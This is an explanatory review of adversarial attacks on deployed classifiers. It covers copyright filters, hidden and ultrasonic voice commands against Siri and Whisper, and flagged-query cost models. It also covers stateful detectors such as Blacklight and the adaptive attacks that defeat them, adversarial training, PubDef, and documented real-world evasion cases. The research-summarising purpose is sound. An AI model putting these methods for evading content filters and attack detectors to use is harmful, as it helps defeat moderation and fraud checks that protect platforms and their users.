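Copyright filters are easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker uploads a file instead of playing audio across a room. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, add that these filters have to be cautious because most uploads contain no protected material. A filter that blocked uncertain matches would block many innocent users, so an attacker only has to make the match uncertain.

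Researchers built a surrogate from the published method of Shazam, an app that identifies songs. The method computes a spectrogram and marks its peaks, the points that are stronger than everything around them. The pattern of peaks is the song's fingerprint, which a matching system looks up in a library. They wrote these steps as a small neural network with fixed filters, so they could compute gradients without training anything.

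The first version of the attack reduced the number of peaks that the altered song shared with the original. It worked almost perfectly on the surrogate, with perturbations people could not notice. However, it could succeed by moving each peak a single step on the spectrogram, and a slightly different system would probably still find the match. The second version therefore penalises any peak that stays within a set distance of an original one. A third version also moves the fingerprint towards that of another song, which makes the changes sound more like a remix.

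The researchers tested original and altered 30-second clips of two hit songs on AudioTag, a music-recognition site, and Content ID, the system YouTube uses to find copyrighted material. Both systems recognised the originals but missed the altered versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, evading AudioTag required an L∞ perturbation of 0.03, which people would not easily notice. Evading Content ID required 0.10, which the researchers call "quite noticeable", although the songs were still easy to recognise.

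Random noise also worked, but it had to be about four times as large as the designed perturbation on AudioTag and three times as large on Content ID, so the designed perturbation has a real but modest advantage. The study tested only two songs, so it shows that the attack was possible in 2019 but does not give a meaningful success rate. People who upload copied music may also accept some audible noise, since the song, like a forbidden picture, only has to stay recognisable.

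### Commands people can't hear at all

News reports about "inaudible commands" often concern a different kind of attack. DolphinAttack, which Chen, Yuan and colleagues describe as an attack on microphone circuits, sends a command as ultrasound, too high for people to hear. The attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with the speech m(t), which gives the signal [1 + m(t)] · cos(ωt). A microphone is slightly nonlinear, so its output includes a small amount of the square of its input:

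[1 + m(t)]² · cos²(ωt) = ½ [1 + m(t)]² + an ultrasonic part

Expanding the first term gives ½ + m(t) + ½ m(t)². The circuit filters out the ultrasonic part and keeps m(t), the spoken command, with some distortion.

In DolphinAttack, the microphone turns an inaudible ultrasound command into an ordinary speech signal. The speech model then transcribes the command correctly, so a more accurate model would not prevent the attack. DolphinAttack worked on Siri, Google Now and the Amazon Echo, but this doesn't show how well their speech models resist adversarial examples. The attack also needs equipment that can produce ultrasound, whereas Devil's Whisper used ordinary portable speakers.

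### Whether the results still apply

Attack results can go out of date within months. The adversarial examples in Devil's Whisper worked on Siri in January 2019 but stopped working in July. The researchers then tried eight songs with plain spoken commands mixed in, and Siri responded to only one. They suspect that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music in the background. If so, the change blocked the attack without making the speech model more robust to perturbations.

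The ZQ-Attack tests suggest such protection may not last. By 2024, songs with hidden commands worked again on Siri on an iPhone 13, although the new attack used different surrogates and a different method. Fang and colleagues also reran KENKU, an earlier attack that uses a few queries to adjust its settings. It still worked for all ten commands on Microsoft's service but for none on Alibaba's, and they suspect Alibaba had updated its system.

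OpenAI's transcription service was easier to test because it ran Whisper large-v2, which anyone can download. ZQ-Attack treated the model as a black box and also fooled its successor, large-v3, for all ten commands. An attacker who knows that a service runs a public model could use white-box methods instead.

Researchers have continued to test commercial systems. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) studies how well attacks on recordings with two sound sources transfer to Microsoft Azure from one of the model types that ZQ-Attack used as surrogates. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri over the air using AudioShield, a defensive method that alters people's speech to stop automatic systems from transcribing their conversations.

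AudioShield worked on all three assistants, but protecting speech is easier than hiding a command, because any sufficiently wrong transcription counts as a success. At 20 centimetres, background noise alone caused enough mistakes for some of the competing methods to count as successful. Many of those methods' other examples were so noisy that the assistants gave no output. An untargeted success rate can therefore include recordings that are too poor to transcribe. The image services similarly misclassified photographs with heavy random noise.

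## What can a provider do to detect or block the attacks?

Most attackers will give up or try something else once an attack takes more effort or money than it is worth, so a provider rarely needs to make an attack impossible. How well a defence works therefore depends on how much effort or money an attack takes with the defence in place.

### The price of a flagged query

The query counts in earlier sections treat all queries alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is misleading for a security filter. Uploading a harmless photograph to a social network costs almost nothing. Uploading one that the filter classifies as forbidden, which they call a flagged query, may get the account restricted or closed. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

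cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × flag cost

Every query incurs the base cost, including the flagged ones.

They counted both kinds of query in label-only attacks on ResNet-50, treating each photograph's original label as the forbidden one. The table shows how many queries two attacks needed to reach a median L∞ perturbation of 8 grey levels. The dollar figures assume a base cost of $0.001 and a flag cost of $1.

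| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Base cost | Cost of flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) | $0.33 | $244 | $244.33 |
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | $3.59 | $1,789 | $1,792.59 |

Flags account for more than 99% of the cost of both attacks. RayS needs about an eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJump, but its cost is about a seventh as high because a larger share of its queries are flagged. Score-based attacks would do even worse by this measure, since they usually start from the forbidden picture and submit only images the classifier labels as forbidden until they succeed.

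The 1,000-to-1 ratio in this example is at the low end of the researchers' estimate for social networks, which ranged from 1,000 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1. They based this estimate on rules published in 2023. Facebook stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but accepted up to 1,000 photographs in one album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day.

Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. They tested a redesigned RayS on a commercial detector of nudity and adult content, using 200 ImageNet pictures that a public detector had confidently labelled unsafe. The commercial detector rates pictures from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. To reach a median perturbation of 32 grey levels, the original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The redesigned version needed 311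 queries, but only 79 were flagged. At seven violations per account, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the redesigned one would use up 12.

A change of 32 grey levels is noticeable, although the content stays recognisable. The numbers of accounts are also calculations, because the detector's provider sells this service to customers who expect to submit forbidden pictures, and it charges the same for every query. This points to a gap in the cost argument, because an attacker can rent the same model that a site rents, as Bhagoji and colleagues noted, and so avoid risking an account on the site while preparing the image. At the example's base cost, 311 queries would cost 31 cents.

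Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that ordinary queries also use up an attacker's accounts. One of the redesigned attacks, which minimises the L2 size of the perturbation, makes around a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. They estimate that on X the flagged queries would use up about 10 accounts and the ordinary ones about 400. The estimate assumes that the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit, instead of waiting until the next day.

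Their own method takes the ratio between the cost of a flagged query and the cost of an ordinary one as an input, and minimises the total cost. It made little difference when flagged queries cost only twice as much as ordinary ones. When they cost 1,000 times as much and the attacker's total budget was equivalent to 250 flagged queries, it roughly halved the perturbation that HopSkipJump reached, from an L2 size of 23.7 to 12.3. The smaller perturbation still changes each pixel value by about 8 grey levels on average, so a high cost for flagged queries limits even an attack designed to account for it.

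### Hiding the scores

A provider can return only a label, without scores. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, this multiplied the number of queries by 54, but better label-only attacks have since narrowed the gap. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran both kinds of attack on the same networks, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label. On ImageNet photographs, the fastest score-based attack took a median of 3,066 queries and the fastest label-only attack 12,625. On small colour photographs, the medians were 760 and 957. The comparison is rough because the attacks measured their perturbations by different norms, but it suggests that hiding scores now multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by between one and four.

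Hiding a classifier's scores hurts honest customers who need them to set a threshold or send borderline pictures to a human reviewer. It also has no effect on label-only attacks or transfer attacks.

### Rate limits and account bans

A rate limit has to be strict to slow these attacks much. Google once accepted 1,800 requests a minute, and at that rate HopSkipJump's 3,591 queries would take two minutes. Under X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, HopSkipJump would take two days and RayS would finish on the first day. A limit low enough to stop RayS would also restrict businesses that submit thousands of pictures for ordinary reasons.

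Bans are a greater obstacle. If an account is banned after seven flags, the attacks in the table would use up 35 accounts for RayS and 256 for HopSkipJump. The deterrent depends on the price of an account. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) suggests raising that price by requiring a credit card or phone number. Li and colleagues are sceptical of bans because attackers with enough resources commonly run many fake accounts, and a ban is a harsh penalty for an innocent user flagged by mistake. They prefer to reject the suspicious query and leave the account open.

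Bans do little against a transfer attack because the attacker sends only finished images. If each image has a one-in-five chance of getting through, and the results are independent, the attacker has a 79% chance of getting one through before the provider flags seven.

### Looking for runs of similar queries

Query-based attacks send long series of almost identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. Stateful detection means spotting an attack by comparing a user's queries with one another over time. Chen and colleagues built the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples:

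1. A small neural network turns each query into a list of 256 numbers. Its training gives similar numbers to pictures that look alike, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar queries in the user's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account and clears its history.

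The detector was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order. In targeted attacks on small colour photographs, Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, while the label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. An attacker would have needed about one account for each detection to alter a single picture. Storing 100 hours of query history would have cost at most 14 cents a month per user at Google's rate limit and prices at the time.

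Both results equal one detection per 51 queries, the earliest a detector that needs 50 earlier queries can react. An attack that finishes within 50 queries would therefore never trigger it. This was a minor weakness in 2019, but DPAttack has since succeeded on commercial labelling services with about 20 queries.

Blacklight, the detector by Li and colleagues, reacts faster and compares queries from all users, so switching accounts does not help the attacker. It works like this:

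1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes mostly disappear.
2. Arrange the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for larger pictures.
3. Combine each run with a secret key and compute its hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any stored fingerprint.

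A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and 3,053 such runs. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, or 0.7% of them, so on average it changes less than one of the 50 hashes.

The table shows Blacklight's results on ImageNet photographs. ECO is a score-based attack that does not estimate gradients.

| Attack | Target returns | Average queries before detection | Share of attack queries detected |
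|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | Scores | 2 | 99.9% |
| NES | Scores | 3 | 97.6% |
| NES | Label | 6 | 95.2% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 7 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 48 | 94.9% |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. Comparing a query with 100,000 stored fingerprints took a few milliseconds, and a million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes.

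Li and colleagues also report that the 2019 detector caught less than 2% of the queries in each attack. The rate is low mostly because the detector clears its history after each detection, so it can flag only about one query in 51. It was built to work with account bans, and this result shows how much it depends on them.

Very short attacks are harder to catch. When Li and colleagues thinned their recorded attacks to 10 queries each, Blacklight detected every ECO attack but only 48% of Boundary Attacks and 31% of label-only NES attacks. Eykholt and colleagues tested a version of Blacklight that stored only the last 50 queries, and in 24 of 100 trials Square Attack fooled an ordinary network before it was detected.

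A stricter detector also rejects more legitimate queries, a trade-off that *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) examines. When Li and colleagues lowered the number of matching hashes that Blacklight tolerates from 25 to 15, the share of Boundary Attacks it detected at a very large perturbation budget rose from 40% to 95%. The share of ordinary pictures it rejected rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. At that rate, a service that handles ten million pictures a day would wrongly reject 74,000 of them.

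These rates come from collections of mostly unrelated photographs, but real users often send similar ones. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among 117,577 photographs of landmarks or among 4,890 recordings of voice commands, which is encouraging because many of the photographs show the same place and many of the recordings contain the same word. A real service could still see more false alarms, because people repost the same joke and security cameras send almost identical frames. The voice-command test measured only false alarms, so it does not show whether Blacklight would catch an attack on a speech recogniser.

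The designers of both detectors tried to evade them and concluded that they resisted evasion well. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) then introduced attacks that adapt to the detector. These attacks raised success rates against four published detectors, including these two, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. A newer detector, described in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), looks for patterns in the target's successive answers as well as similarities between the queries.

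A stateful detector cannot detect a transfer attack that sends no trial queries. It may detect an attacker who trains a surrogate by Papernot and colleagues' method, because that method makes new queries by slightly altering old ones. An attacker who downloads a surrogate doesn't need to send these queries.

### Adding noise

A provider can also add a little randomness to each input or score. In the earlier example of measuring a slope, the filter returned scores of 0.812 and 0.808, a difference of 0.004. If the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.014, more than three times the 0.004 the attacker wants to measure. To reduce that to 0.002, the attacker would have to send the pair of queries 50 times and average the results, which takes 100 queries instead of two.

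The defence is weaker if the attacker takes larger steps. With steps of ±0.05 instead of ±0.01, the scores differ by 0.02, and two repeats are enough for the same relative accuracy. More noise would counter this, but it would also make the scores less useful to customers and could change the decision on borderline pictures.

Noise in the reported scores does not affect label-only attacks, but noise in the input can disrupt them as well as score-based attacks, because it makes labels near the decision boundary vary between queries. Neither kind of noise stops a transfer attack that pushes an image well past the boundary. Designers of newer defences also have to expect attackers to adapt, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) specifically targets adaptive score-based attacks.

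### Adversarial training

The defences so far leave the model unchanged. Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool, by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the aim is to

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the optimizer then updates the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed input.

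Eykholt and colleagues compared two copies of a network that classifies small colour photographs, using a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels. The table shows how many images each copy classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | Square Attack | PGD (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 42.7% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.6% | 81.3% | 51.6% |

Square Attack had almost no effect on the adversarially trained copy in the first experiment. In a second experiment, the researchers let each attack run until it succeeded. All 100 attempts against the adversarially trained copy succeeded, after an average of 72 queries, compared with 63 for the ordinary copy. The two experiments used the same type of network, attack and budget, so the results are hard to reconcile, and it is uncertain how much adversarial training helps.

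The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is much clearer. It was about 10 percentage points here and is larger on ImageNet. There, the best adversarially trained model of one common design classifies 63.0% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 80.4% without this training. Few providers would accept the extra 174,000 mistakes per million ordinary pictures to stop a rare attack.

Adversarial training offers some resistance to both transfer and query-based attacks, but only for the kind of change used in training. For example, the digit classifier that Square Attack defeated with an L2 budget had been trained to resist L∞ attacks. Stickers, rotations and heavy noise also fall outside a small L∞ budget.

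### Training against public models

A provider mainly worried about transfer attacks can train on adversarial examples built on other networks. Chen and colleagues tested an early form of this, ensemble adversarial training, as a complement to their detector. It cut the success rate of FGSM examples from an unfamiliar surrogate from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. The FGSM examples therefore apparently caused no more errors than unaltered pictures did. Boundary Attack still succeeded 95% of the time, though it triggered an average of 391 detections.

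With *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) reduced the loss of accuracy by defending against a narrower threat. They assume that the attacker downloads a public model, runs a known transfer attack on it and sends the result, but cannot train a surrogate or carry out a query-based attack. The defender can then build the same adversarial examples in advance. In the simplest version, each training step uses a randomly chosen public model and attack to alter the images, and the network is trained on both the original and altered images.

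Using every public model would take too much computing, so they looked for a few that differed. Differences in how the models were trained mattered most. They therefore chose one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one trained to cope with blur and other common damage. For small photographs, they added a model with adversarial training for a different norm.

A provider could also train a separate network against each public model and choose among these networks at random. In a test with four public models, the best possible mixture of the four networks would be right 73% of the time against an attacker who also chose optimally. A single network trained against all four models was right between 90% and 96% of the time, depending on which public model the attacker used.

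The next table compares the final defence, also called PubDef, with ordinary adversarial training. The columns for transfer attacks give accuracy against the most damaging of the 264 pairings of 24 public models with 11 attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, transfer attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
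| Best adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 62–63% |

PubDef loses less than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and protects better against transfer attacks, including those built on public models it never trained against. Transfer attacks have become stronger since 2023, so its protection may now be weaker than reported.

PubDef is not designed to stop query-based attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues expect providers to stop these by hiding scores, limiting queries and monitoring for suspicious patterns, but the results of Feng and colleagues cast doubt on monitoring. PubDef is also not guaranteed to work against attackers who train their own surrogates, which is easier now that they can use image generators.

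### Defending the model or the whole system

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers wrongly expect defences to withstand unlimited queries. Attack papers usually set no limit on queries, whereas a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords, and nobody expects the password to withstand unlimited guessing. All 31 defences against adversarial examples in IBM's software toolbox for testing AI security either change the model or filter its inputs.

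One example is a 2023 attack on a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has the detector's weights and knows much of the access log. In one scenario, the attacker knows 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know roughly 140 entries. The attacker would probably need help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the detector altogether.

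They also point out that such a system need not give outsiders any answers to learn from. A public classifier has to return something. Compression and resizing already spoil some attacks on it, and its provider can also combine several imperfect defences with human investigation. Even a detector that an attacker can eventually evade may give the provider time to respond, if the provider is watching for such attacks.

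A defence must still be judged against an attacker who knows how it works. As Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that most proposed defences only hid the gradient and that attackers could easily get around them. Work on stateful detection supports this stricter standard, since two teams tested their own detectors against evasion and a third team still defeated both. Eykholt and colleagues also evaded their version of Blacklight with a simple strategy, although it took extra queries and a correct guess about the detector's settings.

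The two positions are compatible if researchers measure how much effort an attack takes for an informed attacker. Such an attacker need not know the defence's secrets. Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew everything about Blacklight except the key, which changes each time the detector clears its records. That is a reasonable standard, because a provider can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked design. Debenedetti and colleagues propose judging defences by the number of flagged queries an attacker makes before succeeding. However, they did not run their redesigned attacks against stateful detectors, so their figures do not show how hard it would be to beat a filter that uses both bans and similarity checks.

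Some attackers can avoid these costs because they don't need a particular picture to be misclassified. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier was wrong about 8% of the time without any attack, so an attacker who would accept any error would expect to find one after trying about 13 ordinary pictures.

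## Has anyone used these attacks outside research?

Criminals have fooled deployed image classifiers many times, but none of the well-documented cases shows that they did it by optimising an input against a model. A case would count as an incident if it met four conditions:

1. The target was an image or audio classifier in everyday use.
2. The attacker was not a researcher or a tester.
3. The attacker optimised the input against a model, either the target or a surrogate.
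4. There is evidence that the input changed the target's decision.

Optimisation is the hardest of these to establish, because it is seldom possible to tell from an altered picture how its maker chose the alteration. Some cases are also borderline, such as when a filter blocks someone's picture and they blur it a little more and try again, which is a crude query-based attack done by hand.

| Case | Deployed classifier | Attacker outside research | Optimised input | Evidence of effect |
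|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sexual images on Chinese social media (2018) | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Good: the images were online, and detectors missed many of them in tests |
| Phishing pages with edited logos (2022) | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Partial: other parts of the system caught the pages |
| Shanghai tax fraud (from 2018) | Yes | Yes | No sign of it; animated photographs | Good: a prosecution |
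| Face-video fraud in Nanjing, Changsha and Qingdao (reported 2025–2026) | Yes | Yes | No sign of it; synthetic faces | Good: two convictions and a police operation |
| Songs and videos edited to avoid copyright matching | Yes | Yes | No documented case | Weak: mostly anecdotal |
| Test of a commercial face identification service by MITRE | Yes | No | Yes | Good, but only in an exercise |

### Altered sexual images

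Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) published the first systematic study of altered images posted by criminals, *Stealthy Porn*. Between March and August 2018, they collected about four million pictures from two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblog Sina Weibo. Both platforms ban sexual images, but advertisers of pornography, gambling and other illegal products post them anyway, usually with a QR code or contact details, and alter them to get past automatic filters.

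The researchers built a tool that looked for pictures containing text or a QR code, found the people in them and checked each person separately for nudity. This works because an advertiser who obscures everything loses the audience. They ran the flagged pictures through detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the 4,353 that at least one detector missed.

Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the altered pictures, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures make the detectors look worse than they are, because the researchers had already excluded every picture that all four caught. A harmless picture that the tool flagged by mistake would also appear to have evaded all four, although Yuan and colleagues describe their finds as confirmed.

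The next table shows how the advertisers altered the pictures. The shares add up to more than 100% because many pictures had several edits.

| Edit | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the body | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick pattern | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 1.0% |

To test whether such edits are enough on their own, the researchers applied five of them, each at four strengths, to 250 ordinary sexual images. With suitable settings, all five made Google's and Yahoo's detectors less likely to flag the images, so advertisers didn't need to compute adversarial perturbations.

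Yuan and colleagues also searched for computed perturbations by looking for clear pictures with almost no visible change that still got past all four detectors. They found none. To check that their tool could have found such pictures, they tested it on 200 adversarial examples made with a white-box attack on Yahoo's public model, and it flagged 196 of them.

Finding none among 4,353 pictures would normally suggest a true share below about 0.07%, but the search could have missed some. A perturbation optimised against one filter would often fail to fool the other three, and the researchers would then have missed it. Almost half of the pictures also contained visible noise, which an advertiser could have optimised. The study did not compare this noise with random noise of the same strength, though that would have helped to settle the question.

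The largest advertising campaign is the closest to a query-based attack. Over three months, it used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 pictures, 1,238 of which were different edits of a single image. The advertisers may have been testing which edits the platform would leave up, or they may just have wanted each copy to look new so that the platform couldn't match it to copies it had already removed.

By the end of August, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered pictures, but 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. The advertisers had hijacked some of these accounts from ordinary users, so they may have lost little when an account was banned.

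The problem may be mostly regional. In a smaller search of Twitter, the researchers found only six such images among 80,000. They think strict censorship gives advertisers in China more reason to disguise their pictures.

### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a company's login page to steal passwords. Some phishing detectors are partly image classifiers because they compare a page's logo and layout with those of well-known brands. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a security company that had such a detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which analysts then had to check by hand.

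Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small group of the others and published 100 of them as examples of evasion. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, added the case to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of that record, lists the tricks:

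| Trick | Count |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised login form | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages must have combined several tricks. Anyone with an image editor could have made these changes, and Eykholt and colleagues also conclude that none of the pages used a published adversarial attack. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), which draws on a much larger collection of real phishing pages, gives a similar example in which a phisher put Facebook's name in capitals and changed the font.

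It is less clear how well the tricks worked. According to the ATLAS record, the pages evaded the model that compares their appearance with known brands, but other parts of the system identified them as phishing. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the 9,000 pages as false negatives, meaning phishing pages that the detector missed. Apruzzese and colleagues say only that the detector was uncertain about them, in which case the pages would go to an analyst instead of reaching victims.

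The researchers' choice of pages also limits what they could find, because if a phisher had optimised a page until the detector confidently accepted it, that page would not have been among the uncertain ones. The sample is therefore good evidence about attackers who partly succeeded, but provides little evidence about any who succeeded completely.

Crude edits can also make the people a phisher wants to fool suspicious. Yuan, Hao and colleagues asked 470 people to judge pages in two studies, one with ordinary phishing pages and one with altered pages, including some of the 100 real ones. People recognised the real altered pages as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages. They knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual, but this applied to both groups. A subtler perturbation could therefore help a phisher, in principle.

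Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing pages and detectors. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so using fewer queries may have taken more time. The contest shows that skilled people may choose manual methods even when the goal is to minimize queries, though it was not a real-world attack.

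### Face-verification fraud

The Shanghai tax fraud is the case involving the most money. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors charged two people who had been operating since 2018. They bought identity details and high-definition photographs on the black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, and a modified phone sent these videos to the government's tax platform instead of live camera footage. The platform accepted the videos, which allowed the group's shell company to issue fake invoices.

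MITRE (2023) calls this an "adversarial attack" that caused losses of over $77 million. AVID (2023), another database of AI failures, lists it under "Adversarial Example" and says the pair collected $77 million. The newspaper, however, gives 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million) as the value of the fake invoices, so the fraudsters' profit and the lost tax could both have been much smaller.

"Adversarial example" is also the wrong label, because the system matched the video to the right face, the one in the stolen photographs. It failed to detect that no living person was in front of the camera, and a human checking the same video might have made the same mistake. The ATLAS record, copied in PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, lists eight steps, none of which involves optimising the video against a model. Eykholt and colleagues call the case "more of a brute-force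 attack" but still count it as real evasion. Counting it as evasion is fair in a broad sense, since the group did defeat a deployed image classifier, but the case is not evidence that criminals use transfer or query-based attacks.

Newer cases follow the same pattern, with better software for making the faces. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports of AI incidents:

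- In Nanjing, a man bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per account, and received a prison sentence of four and a half years (OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025)).
- In Qingdao, police broke up a network that had made over 50,000 face videos, which fraudsters used to register fake accounts and run scams (OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026)).
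- In Changsha, a student used face videos to help steal over 50,000 yuan (OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026)).

In the Changsha case, the student used the face images and authentication codes to reset victims' payment passwords, according to a judge quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*, so the videos alone were apparently not enough.

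None of these reports mentions anyone optimising a video against the verification model. A group that makes 50,000 videos probably learns which software gets past which checks, but that would be trial and error between tools, which is much cruder than adjusting a single video according to the model's outputs.

### Edited songs and videos

People who upload copied music and films often change the speed or pitch, mirror the picture or add a border, hoping that a copyright filter won't find a match. Some presumably try several versions. Changing the speed or pitch means adjusting only one number, so a few uploads may be enough to find a version that gets through.

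Evading upload filters such as YouTube's Content ID is probably the most common kind of evasion in this section and the least well documented, because uploaders who succeed have no reason to report it. The clearest evidence that an optimised perturbation can fool Content ID comes from researchers who altered two hit songs in 2019, so it isn't an example of use outside research.

### Incident databases

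Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They published in early 2023, so their search does not cover later entries.

ATLAS is broader, because it includes tests as well as crimes. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it grades each technique by the evidence behind it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a test on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been part of a real attack. The grade can mislead someone looking for optimised attacks, because a technique such as "Evade AI Model" covers many methods, and a single fraud with an animated photograph would be enough to make it "realized".

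The ATLAS cases that did involve optimisation or surrogate models came from researchers and testers. Eykholt and colleagues review two of them. In one, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter attached its scores to the messages it scanned. They sent it many emails, trained a surrogate on the scores and used the surrogate to design messages that got past the filter. Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers in a similar way. In the other case, the security company Kaspersky attacked its own malware detector using a surrogate.

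The closest match for images is a case in which MITRE's own testers used an altered physical object to try to make a commercial face identification service return a wrong identity they had chosen. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* classifies it as an exercise. In December 2025, ATLAS added another face-recognition case, in which testers at the biometrics company iProov got past identity checks with face-swapping software and a virtual camera. They did this in a test environment, according to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025).

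ATLAS has grown quickly since then. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and over 45 new techniques from one project. It highlights threats to language models and to AI agents, which are programs that take actions with little human oversight. If security teams now spend most of their time on those systems, attacks on image and audio classifiers could become less likely to reach the catalogue, even if they were as common as before.

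### Protective use

Many ordinary people have used optimised perturbations to protect their privacy. The best-known tool is Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago that alters photographs to hinder face recognition. People had downloaded it more than 840,000 times by 2022.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues, some of whom also designed the Blacklight detector, describe how it works in *Fawkes* (2020). A face-recognition network turns each photograph x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), and photographs of the same person give similar lists. Fawkes takes a photograph of somebody else, x_T, and looks for a perturbation δ that will

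minimise distance( Φ(x + δ), Φ(x_T) )

while keeping the visible change below a limit. To a person, the altered photograph still shows the user. To the network, it resembles the other person.

The user then posts only altered photographs. If a company trains a recogniser on them, the recogniser will learn to link the user's name with the wrong list of numbers. When a camera later takes an ordinary photograph of the user, the recogniser should fail to find a match. Fawkes therefore works by data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from. The later photograph has no perturbation, so it is not an adversarial example.

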